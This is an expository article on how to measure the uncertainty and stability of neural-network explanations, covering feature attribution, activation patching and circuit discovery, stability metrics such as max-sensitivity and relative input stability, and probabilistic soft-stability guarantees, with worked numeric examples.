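# Measuring the Uncertainty of Model Explanations

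## What can change when a model's explanation changes

An explanation of a neural network describes why the network gave a particular output or how it carries out a particular task. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs fit the data, but people cannot tell what rule the network follows by reading the weights. Researchers therefore apply a further method to the trained network and usually report one result, either a ranking of the inputs that mattered or a diagram of the internal parts at work. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for simulation models, warns scientists and engineers that such results can look deceptively precise. Retraining the network, drawing a new data sample or changing a software setting may produce a different ranking or diagram. Measuring an explanation's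 uncertainty means finding out how much the explanation changes when one of these things changes.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output of a model. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a loan application. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write a network's input as x = (x₁, …, x_N) and its output as S(x). An attribution method returns N numbers, one per feature. One simple score is the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes. Another is gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

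Ancona and colleagues compare gradient and gradient times input on a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂ whatever the sums are, so x₂ ranks first. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, gradient times input gives 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 for x₁ and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. These two scores add up to the final capital of $115,000.

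Both calculations are correct. The gradient shows where one more dollar would earn the most, and gradient times input shows where the existing total came from. Gradient times input also compares the investor with one who put in nothing, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes it as a method with an implicit baseline. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, the contribution of feature i relative to a baseline x̃ is βᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), which *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats as the canonical definition. If the baseline is instead an investor with $95,000 in x₁ and nothing in x₂, the scores become 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, so x₂ leads again even though the model and the input are the same.

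Real networks are not linear. Their gradients differ from one input to the next, and features interact, so one number per feature cannot capture everything. Integrated gradients, a common method, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between them. SHAP, another common method, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It measures how the output changes when a feature joins a subset of the other features, and averages this change over the subsets. Since a network cannot run with a feature missing, SHAP fills in absent features with values from a background dataset of other cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the exact calculation for d features needs 2^(d−1) subsets per feature. With 20 features that is 524,288 subsets each, so practical versions of SHAP work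 from samples.

### Circuits, patching and pruning

Input attribution does not show what happens inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer those internal workings, and it treats the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes can be attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. An edge runs from one component's output to another's input. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that captures a specific behaviour of the model.

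Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter. They replace one component's activity with the activity it had on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model. The analyst first runs a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the components' activity. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted run with one component's activity restored from the clean run. If the model then answers "Paris", that component is important for producing the answer.

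A common metric for the effect of patching is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, patching has restored (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5 of the lost performance. The analyst could instead have measured the probability of "Paris", or corrupted the run by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of "Eiffel Tower" rather than by swapping landmarks.

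A single patching score covers one component on one pair of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe how an analyst builds a circuit from many such scores. The analyst scores every edge on every pair of prompts in a dataset, averages each edge's scores, and applies a selection rule to decide which edges to keep. Méloux et al. treat each average as an estimate of the edge's score over the whole population of such prompts, so the circuit depends on the sample and the selection rule as well as on the model. Patching every edge exactly takes a lot of compute, so many researchers approximate it by multiplying the gradient of the metric by the difference between clean and corrupted activations. This applies the gradient-times-input method to activations inside the network, with one of the two runs as the baseline.

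An attribution graph has finer nodes and covers a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic train a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from a large stock of units, few of which are active at once. These units, called learned features, are internal patterns such as "in an acronym", different from the input features of the previous pages. The graph's nodes are the learned features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens (pieces of text), the candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the second network fails to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the source's linear connection to the target. To make the connections linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their values for that prompt, so the graph shows what information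 moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions.

Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the analyst prunes the graph. *Circuit Tracing* adds up each node's influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths, ranks the nodes, and keeps the top ones until they hold about 80 per cent of the influence. It then keeps the edges that carry about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary; they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person can read. Different thresholds keep different edges, which is the starting point of *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026).

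### Five sources of variation

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, write an explanation as a function of the input, the model and the parameters of the explanation method. That last item covers matters that are worth separating, and a circuit also depends on a set of prompts. A fuller version has five arguments:

explanation = E(x, f, D, r, s)

Here x is the input, f is the trained model, D is the data sample the method uses, r is the method's own random draws, and s is the settings the analyst chooses.

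| What varies | Example in feature attribution | Example in circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Input (x) | the same image with slight noise | the same request in other words |
| Trained model (f) | a copy trained from other initial weights | a copy trained from other initial weights |
| Data sample (D) | the background cases behind SHAP's missing features | the prompts behind each edge's average score |
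| Random draws (r) | the subsets of features that SHAP happens to sample | the particular noise that corrupts a prompt |
| Analyst's settings (s) | the baseline | the metric, the corruption method, the pruning thresholds |

A stability measure varies one argument, holds the other four fixed and reports how much the result spreads. Holding the rest fixed is what allows the analyst to say where the spread came from. If someone retrains the model and also reruns SHAP with new random draws, a changed ranking could come from either. Hwang and colleagues therefore give the model one random seed and the explainer another and vary them separately. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.)

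Training has several sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random units. These can also be varied one at a time, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) do in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that perform about equally well on the same task. The paper uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for cases where such models predict the same class for the same input but associate it with different features. An attribution can therefore be correct for one model and still depend on which model training happened to produce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point against methods that explain a model after the fact.

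An explanation that is stable under one source of variation may be unstable under another. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) computes repeatability by running a method several times on the same input with different seeds and averaging the similarity of the results. Gradient times input makes no random draws on an ordinary network with fixed weights, so its repeatability is perfect, but its attribution could still be very different if the network were retrained. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, can fail the repeatability test even though the network has not changed.

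The five sources sometimes overlap. When SHAP software picks 100 background cases at random, the data sample and the explainer's random draws change together. An analyst's decision to compare a rejected applicant only with approved applicants is a setting, and it changes the quantity being estimated because, as Hwang and colleagues point out, the background distribution is part of the definition of the Shapley value. Using more background cases reduces sampling noise but does not determine which population is the right comparison, just as more computation would not determine whether the investor's baseline should be zero or $95,000. A spread across analyst settings may therefore combine conflicting estimates of one quantity with correct estimates of different quantities.

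### Uncertain predictions and uncertain explanations

Predictive uncertainty is the uncertainty in a model's output. A common way to measure it is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and take the variance of their predictions. Explanation uncertainty is how unsure we should be of the explanation, regardless of the predictive uncertainty.

Hwang and colleagues give the example of a loan application. A credit-risk classifier rejects an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. SHAP ranks her credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan as the three main factors. When an analyst repeats the procedure with the same trained model and application, the top three are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The rejection and its confidence are unchanged, but Alice now has two lists with nothing in common and no way to tell which factors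 to act on if she wants to reapply.

A prediction can also be uncertain when its explanation is exact. A linear scoring model may put an applicant exactly on the line between approval and rejection, while each column's contribution to the score, relative to a stated baseline, can be calculated exactly. Researchers can also attribute an ensemble's disagreement to input features, but this explains the uncertainty of the prediction and does not measure how reliable the explanation is.

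### Stability, faithfulness and overlap

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers usually test it by intervening on the model. For a circuit, they can disable everything outside it and count how often its output differs from the full model's, which Méloux and colleagues call circuit error. Stability is how little an explanation changes when one named factor varies and the rest stay fixed. An explainer that returned the same ranking for every input and every model would be perfectly stable but useless. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which certain methods for highlighting important pixels produce similar images for a trained network and for one with random weights. Instability also doesn't prove that an explanation is false. If a network has two redundant routes to the same answer, two searches may each find a different route,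 and both circuits may reproduce the behaviour.

To compare two circuits, or two lists of top features, many researchers use the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If circuit A has edges a, b, c and d, and circuit B has edges c, d, e and f, they share two of six distinct edges, so the index is 2/6, or about 0.33. This is below 0.5, even though half of each circuit's edges are in the other, because the union includes the unmatched edges of both. Alice's two lists of three features have no features in common, so their index is 0/6, or 0.

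The Jaccard index ignores weights and order, so two lists with the same three features in opposite order score 1. It also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a circuit of four edges that lies wholly inside a circuit of forty scores only 4/40, or 0.1. The meaning of a score depends on how many edges there were to choose from. Two random selections of four edges from a graph of eight share two on average, so a score of 0.33 is about what chance would give. Two random selections of four edges from a graph of 10,000 would almost never share even one, so 0.33 would be strong agreement.

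## How far an attribution moves when its input moves slightly

A saliency map shows a feature attribution for an image as a picture, with the highest-scoring pixels brightest. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that such a map can change greatly when the image changes too little for a person to notice. They found small alterations to photographs that kept the network's predicted label but changed its explanation. They did this for plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a baseline input. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes one result in which the network labels a monarch butterfly correctly before and after the alteration, but the bright pixels move to some green leaves in the background.

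The gradient at an image points in the direction in which the network's output rises fastest. If the output surface curves sharply, a small change to the image can turn the gradient without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues studied this curvature through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) found that even without an attacker, minimal random noise visibly changed the explanations that popular methods gave.

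### Ratios and maximum distances

To measure this movement, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Write e(x) for the list of attribution scores at input x, and ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. Their measure is the largest ratio among inputs x′ close to x:

max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

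This measure is a local version of a Lipschitz constant. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider only nearby inputs, because two very different images need not have similar explanations. They use the values to compare methods and set no passing threshold.

Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity in 2019. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as the largest value of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ over all inputs x′ within a distance r of x, without dividing by the size of the input change. Analysts usually estimate it by sampling. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) sets r to 0.1, takes 50 samples for each image, rescales every map to the same length and keeps the largest difference. This estimate can be too low but not too high, because the 50 samples may miss the input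 that changes the explanation most. Some analysts also report the average difference. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the maximum as well as the average, because one large deviation can matter in a high-stakes decision even when the average looks acceptable.

Measures of input sensitivity change the input slightly while holding the model, the data sample and the analyst's settings fixed. The analyst also has to fix the explainer's random draws, or sampling noise from a method such as LIME will look like sensitivity to the input. Soft stability differs from these measures because it perturbs the explanation rather than the input.

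### Relative input, representation and output stability

A ratio of this kind treats any large change in the explanation of a nearby input as a fault. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the model may behave differently at the two inputs, in which case an accurate explanation should change too. They propose three measures that share a numerator. It is the size of the percentage change in the attribution, Δe = (e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x), dividing feature by feature. Write z(x) for the activity of a hidden layer and h(x) for the logits, the model's raw output scores. The measures are:

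Relative input stability: RIS = max ‖Δe‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

Relative representation stability: RRS = max ‖Δe‖ / ‖(z(x) − z(x′)) / z(x)‖

Relative output stability: ROS = max ‖Δe‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. Each maximum is taken over sampled neighbours that the model puts in the same class as x, so an explanation of an approval is never compared with an explanation of a rejection. A small positive constant replaces any smaller denominator to prevent division by zero. The output version (ROS) uses the difference in logits rather than the percentage change, so it depends on the scale of the logits. If a model's logits were all ten times larger and its attributions stayed the same, its ROS would be ten times smaller.

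The representation version, RRS, matters because a model can put two inputs in the same class while processing them differently. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to separate two rings of points. When they perturb a point slightly, the network puts all the perturbed copies in the original class, but for some copies the hidden activity is far from that of the original and close to that of points in the other class. Suppose an attribution changes by 100 per cent when the input changes by 1 per cent, giving an RIS of 1 / 0.01 = 100. If the hidden activity also changed by 1 per cent, the RRS is 100 too, and the explanation changed much more than the hidden activity did. If the hidden activity changed by 50 per cent, the RRS is only 1 / 0.5 = 2, because the model's processing also changed a great deal.

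RRS compares the sizes of two changes but does not measure whether the attribution moved to the features that the model now uses. An RRS of 2 therefore does not mean that the attribution changed correctly. Even an explainer that shuffled its scores at random would get a lower RRS on a model with more volatile internal activity.

### Near-zero scores

Percentage changes allow comparisons between methods whose scores have very different ranges, but they give great weight to features with scores near zero. Suppose an input (1, 1) has attribution (1.0, 0.01), and moving the input to (1.01, 1) changes the attribution to (1.0, 0.02). The second feature's score doubles, but the input and the attribution have each moved by 0.01, so the absolute ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.

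For RIS, the percentage changes in the attribution are 0 for the first feature and 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 for the second, ignoring signs, so the numerator is 1. The percentage change in the input is 0.01, so RIS is 1 / 0.01 = 100. If the first score had risen by 0.01 instead of the second, the numerator would have been 0.01 and RIS would have been 1. The same change in score therefore makes RIS a hundred times larger when it occurs in the feature that hardly matters. An analyst would say that feature 1 dominates both before and after the change.

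*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) also reports relative input stability, but divides the length of the whole change by the length of the whole vector. The example then gives (0.01 / 1.00005) / (0.01 / 1.414), or about 1.4. Two papers can therefore report values of "relative input stability" that differ by a factor of 70 for the same attributions.

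The difference also affects a bound that Agarwal and colleagues give. They claim that

RIS < λ₁ · L₁ · RRS

where L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layer and λ₁ depends on the sizes of the input and of the hidden activity. The reasoning is that a layer with a small L₁ cannot turn a small input change into a large internal one. An attribution that is stable relative to the internal activity must then be fairly stable relative to the input. They give a similar bound for RRS in terms of ROS and the Lipschitz constant of the output layer. Their proof, however, treats the length of a feature-by-feature percentage change as if it were the length of the change divided by the length of the vector. In the example above those two quantities are 1 and about 0.01. With whole-vector lengths the bound does follow, with λ₁ = ‖x‖ / ‖z(x)‖, although the paper prints this fraction upside down. In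 the experiments no measured RIS exceeded the computed bound, which was on average 233 per cent higher than the measured values.

### The comparison of seven methods

Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on three datasets about people. German Credit covers 1,000 bank clients, and the model predicts whether each is a good or bad credit risk. COMPAS covers 18,876 defendants, and the model predicts bail or no bail. Adult covers 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

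They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigned random scores. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. For each model, they drew 100 test cases and made 50 perturbed copies of each, adding Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.05 to the numerical columns. They redrew each yes-or-no column from a distribution with a 3 per cent chance of a 1, to make unrealistic cases less likely.

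None of the seven methods was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures (RRS and ROS), ahead of the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average. Median RIS, the input measure, was lower than median RRS and ROS for every method. This cannot show that attributions follow the input more steadily than they follow the model, because the three measures have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators.

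SmoothGrad's lead is partly due to its design. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the noise it averages over. Choosing a larger σ lowers this limit. Agarwal and colleagues set SmoothGrad's noise to 0.05, the same value they used to create the neighbours, so the method had already averaged over changes of roughly the size that the test applied.

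They also tested the idea behind RRS only weakly, because they measured activity in the first hidden layer before its ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. Activity there is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so a given change in the input shifts it by the same amount whatever the starting input. A unit that switches on between x and x′ adds nothing extra to the distance. Activity in a deeper layer, or in the same layer after the ReLU, would reflect more of the changes in internal route that motivated the measure.

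### A constant attribution scores perfectly

If an explainer returns the scores (10, 1.05) for every input, the numerator of every ratio above is 0, and so is max-sensitivity.

The linear model of an investor's capital in the previous section, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, shows why the score alone cannot reveal the fault. The model's gradient is (1.05, 10) everywhere, so this correct attribution is also constant and scores 0, the same as the reversed one. Gradient times input gives 1.05·x₁ and 10·x₂, each of which changes by the same percentage as its input, so its RIS is exactly 1. It therefore scores as less stable than a meaningless attribution, even though it is correct and responds to the investor's actual sums.

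Infidelity, the companion measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, does separate the two constants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives it as the average of

(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

over random changes I to the input. It compares the drop in output that the attribution predicts with the drop that occurs. If the investor puts one dollar less into x₁, the capital falls by 1.05. The gradient predicts 1.05 and has no error. The reversed attribution predicts 10, for a squared error of about 80.

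Some methods in use also trade accuracy for steadiness. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust of their methods but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. They measured fidelity by setting groups of pixels to baseline values and checking whether the output fell as the attributions predicted. Myana and colleagues revealed the pixels of an image in order of attribution and recorded how fast the model's confidence rose. SmoothGrad did worst of six methods on all six networks in their main comparison.

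### When random noise looks like an attack

Many studies of saliency maps use top-k intersection, the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top k after the input changes. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this measure exaggerates fragility. If every bright pixel moves one place to the left, the intersection can fall close to zero even though the map looks the same to a viewer. They report that, by this measure, random noise can look as damaging as a change designed to disrupt the explanation. On ImageNet, with the standard ResNet50 network, random noise reduced the top-k intersection for integrated gradients to 0.26.

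Their alternative counts a top pixel as matched if it lies within a small window around a top pixel in the other map. With 7-by-7-pixel windows, the score for the same noise rose from 0.26 to 0.71, and it reached 0.84 when they also forced the top pixels to spread out across the image. For one flower photograph under a deliberate attack, top-k intersection was 0.14, while the version with 5-by-5 windows and spread-out pixels gave 0.95.

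Part of that rise is automatic because each 7-by-7 window holds 49 pixels. The windows around 1,000 well-separated pixels could cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, a common size for ImageNet, so two unrelated maps could match closely. Two random choices of 1,000 pixels from such an image would have an ordinary intersection of about 0.02, so 0.26 is far above chance even though it looks low. Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of maps, and 70 per cent of the answers agreed with the window-based measure. Answers counted as agreement if people found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the altered map.

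Rotating an image raises a similar difficulty. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tests attributions under rotation, translation, brightness changes, noise and image compression, comparing them only where the predicted class stays the same. Attributions were less stable under rotation than under noise. But when an object rotates, its explanation should rotate with it, and the procedure as described compares the two maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back. Even an ideal explainer would therefore show some of the instability the paper reports.

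Their results also show that an attribution's measured stability depends on how the maps are compared. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the activity of a late layer, ranked values across the whole image almost the same way on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Its top 100 values overlapped much less, with a Jaccard index of only 0.31. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse 7 by 7 grid blurs out local changes.

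### Testing the stability measures

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested max-sensitivity and its average version on cases where they believed they knew the correct score. For the stable case, they trained a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, on 50,000 synthetic images and read the explanation for each image directly from the tests applied to it. Both measures gave 0.000, the score for perfect stability. For the unstable case, they replaced the predictions and explanations with random numbers. They expected a score of 1, but max-sensitivity gave 0.011 and the average version 0.010. They conclude that both measures are unreliable and attribute this to the measures' restriction to a small neighbourhood around the input.

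The published formula does not explain that result. If the explainer draws fresh random scores for each neighbour, two maps of d scores from a standard normal distribution will lie about √(2d) apart, or about 14 for a map of 100 pixels, however small the neighbourhood is. Values near 0.01 more likely come from rescaling in the software or some other implementation detail. A random map drawn once and reused for every neighbour would score exactly 0, because it would be another constant attribution.

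The assumption that a correct explanation of a decision tree must be perfectly stable is doubtful. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a tree that first splits on the second feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. If it does, a correct explainer must give very different attributions for two nearly identical inputs. *ExSum* still counts robustness as desirable, since a model whose reasons keep changing is harder for people to understand.

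A model that changes smoothly causes fewer such conflicts. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves lower bounds on the robustness of SHAP and several other explainers. These bounds depend on the probability that the model is smooth near an input. A bad stability score may therefore mean that the model needs to be smoother, and replacing the explainer would not help if it was reporting real jumps in the model.

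### Which inputs count as similar

Kiourti and colleagues try to separate the explainer's instability from the model's by changing the definition of a neighbour. They count x′ as a neighbour of x if it lies within a distance ρ of x and its logit for the predicted class differs from that of x by no more than δ. They average ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ over these neighbours and call the result output similarity-based robustness.

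Random noise is a poor way to find these inputs. For one image, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it in 85 per cent. Kiourti and colleagues therefore train a separate image generator for each image they test, using about 1,500 copies of that image and a penalty that steers the logit towards the allowed range.

Kiourti and colleagues then compared well-trained networks with versions trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. An ordinary sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on all three image collections. The researchers take this as a sign that it measures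 the explainer and not how well the model was trained.

Consistent rankings across models are weaker evidence than they seem, because an explainer's stability depends on the model. The plain gradient is perfectly stable on a linear model and can be very unstable on a sharply curved one, so a correct measure could rank the methods differently when the model changes. The condition on the logit is also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues choose a large δ so that the generator can find a wide range of images, which makes the condition not much stricter than keeping the predicted class. Even when two inputs have equal logits, the model may compute them in different ways, as in the rings example of Agarwal and colleagues.

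### Model response and weight variation

Myana and colleagues divide the change in an attribution into two parts. Their method, entropy-regularised integrated gradients, follows a straight path from a baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does. At each step the model's output f changes a little, and the method shares that change out among the features:

attribution of feature i = ∫ wᵢ df, with wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

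Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point on the path, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The analyst chooses τ, called the temperature. Suppose two features each have a squared gradient of 1, and so a weight of 0.5, and a small change in the input raises the second squared gradient to 2. The second feature's weight then rises to more than 0.999 with τ = 0.1, to 0.58 with τ = 3, and to only 0.5025 with τ = 100.

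When the input changes slightly, the attribution changes by approximately

∫ wᵢ · Δ(df/dt) dt + ∫ Δwᵢ · (df/dt) dt

where t marks the position along the path. The first integral is the model response. It keeps the old weights and records how the output now changes along the path. The second integral is the weight variation, which keeps the old output changes and shares them out differently. Myana and colleagues prove an upper limit for each. The limit on the model response does not depend on τ, while the leading term of the limit on weight variation is proportional to 1 / (2τ), so doubling τ halves it. The proof assumes that the model's gradient is itself Lipschitz, which is not true of a plain ReLU network because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on.

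They tested stability with 50 random perturbations of each of 100 ImageNet photographs. On a network called ResNet101 they obtained these values, where lower is more stable:

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability (whole-vector version) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| IDGI, which weights features by squared gradients | 0.010 | 18.7 |
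| Entropy-regularised integrated gradients, τ = 3 | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

The new method beats integrated gradients by a factor of about 8,000 on max-sensitivity but by about 28 on relative input stability. The paper's version of max-sensitivity does not adjust for the size of the scores, so a method with small scores everywhere gets a low value. SmoothGrad is more stable than integrated gradients on one measure and less stable on the other.

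A high temperature also brings the map close to the constant attribution, because the weights approach equality as τ grows and every pixel receives nearly the same share of the output. Such a map is steady but cannot show which pixels mattered. Myana and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a middle temperature and chose τ = 3, where their method was on average 0.44 per cent ahead of the strongest alternative on fidelity tests. An almost flat map can pass those tests if its tiny differences are in the right order, because they use only the ranking of the pixels. It can also do well on the stability measures in the table, which use only distances between scores, even if small perturbations reshuffle its ranking.

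Myana and colleagues think the model response is the change a faithful method should reflect, but they acknowledge that the weights also carry information. If the model starts to rely on a different pixel at x′, the gradients change and the weights shift towards that pixel. A higher temperature damps this real change along with the noise.

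## Attributions reported with a probability

The stability measures in the previous section measure how far an attribution moves when the input changes. Soft stability, which Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead measures how often the model's prediction stays the same after small additions to the explanation. A soft stability of 0.95 means that 95 per cent of these additions leave the prediction unchanged. BayesLIME, an extension of LIME, also reports a probability, but it applies to a feature's score. Its 95 per cent interval is a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing that score.

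### Adding features to an explanation

Jin and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of selected features, such as the highest-scoring quarter, and blank out the rest of the input before running the model. For one photograph, a network still predicted "loggerhead sea turtle" from only the regions LIME selected. When the researchers revealed three more regions, the prediction changed to "coral reef". They argue that if an explanation is good, the prediction should stay the same when the model sees a little more of the input.

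Write α for the explanation, as a list of ones (selected) and zeros (hidden), and x ⊙ α for the input with the hidden features blanked out. The explanation is hard-stable with radius r if the model predicts the same class for x ⊙ α and x ⊙ α′, for every α′ that adds up to r features to α. This definition comes from Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. Soft stability asks how often the prediction holds instead of whether it always does. Its measure is the stability rate:

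τᵣ = Pr[f(x ⊙ α′) and f(x ⊙ α) give the same class]

Here α′ is drawn uniformly at random from all the sets that add at most r features. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability.

In their image experiments, Jin and colleagues cut each picture into 196 patches and selected 49, leaving 147 hidden. With r = 2 there are 1 + 147 + 10,731 = 10,879 possible sets. Suppose that one hidden patch changes the prediction whenever it appears, and no other patch matters. That patch is in 147 of the sets, so τ₂ is 0.986, although the explanation is not hard-stable even at radius 1. The stability rate can also separate explanations that look alike, such as the LIME and SHAP explanations of one image on DebugML, the research group's site, which have rates of 0.37 and 0.76 at radius 2.

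Because every set within the radius is equally likely to be drawn, most draws have the sizes with the most possible sets. At radius 2, nearly 99 per cent of the sets add exactly two patches, because there are far more pairs than single patches. At radius 100, a typical draw adds about 74 patches, because there are many more ways to choose 74 patches from 147 than to choose 100. Very few sets add more than about 90 patches, so increasing the radius beyond that can hardly change the rate.

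### Estimating the rate from 150 samples

Checking every set is feasible at radius 2 but not at radius 10, where there are about 10¹⁵ sets. Jin and colleagues instead draw N sets at random, run the model on each, and report the fraction τ̂ that keep the prediction. Each run gives a 1 or a 0, and the runs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such results can stray from its true value:

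Pr(|τ̂ − τ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

To be wrong by ε or more with probability at most δ, the analyst sets the right-hand side to δ or less and takes logarithms:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.1, so N must be at least ln(20) / 0.02 = 149.8, or 150 samples. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 600 samples. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a large image needs no more samples than a short sentence. The inequality is conservative. If the true rate is 0.5, the chance that an estimate from 150 samples is off by more than 0.1 is only a little over 1 per cent.

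The stability rate measures how stable the explanation is, and the 90 per cent confidence applies to the estimate of that rate. More samples would narrow the error around the LIME explanation's estimated rate of 0.37 but would not move the true rate towards 1.

Jin and colleagues also use the samples to certify hard stability. If more than a fraction ε of the sets changed the prediction, the chance of drawing N sets that all kept it would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε and δ at 0.1, 22 samples are enough, and 150 unchanged predictions reduce ε to about 0.015. This guarantee is weaker than hard stability itself, which allows no exceptions. In the example with one harmful patch, 150 random draws would all miss it about 13 per cent of the time, and the explanation would pass. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical certificate may not be enough in some high-stakes settings, because it does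 not guard against an adversary who looks for the exception.

### Smoothing the classifier

Xue and colleagues obtained a guarantee for every set by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier averages the original model's class probabilities over many copies of the input, each of which keeps a visible feature with probability λ. A newly revealed feature appears in only a fraction λ of the copies, so it can move a class probability by at most λ. Revealing r features can lower the leading class by at most λr and raise the runner-up by at most λr. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

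(p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

With λ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the radius is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Even a completely certain classifier gets a radius of only 2. A smaller λ gives a larger radius but hides more of the input and lowers accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original model that an analyst may want to explain.

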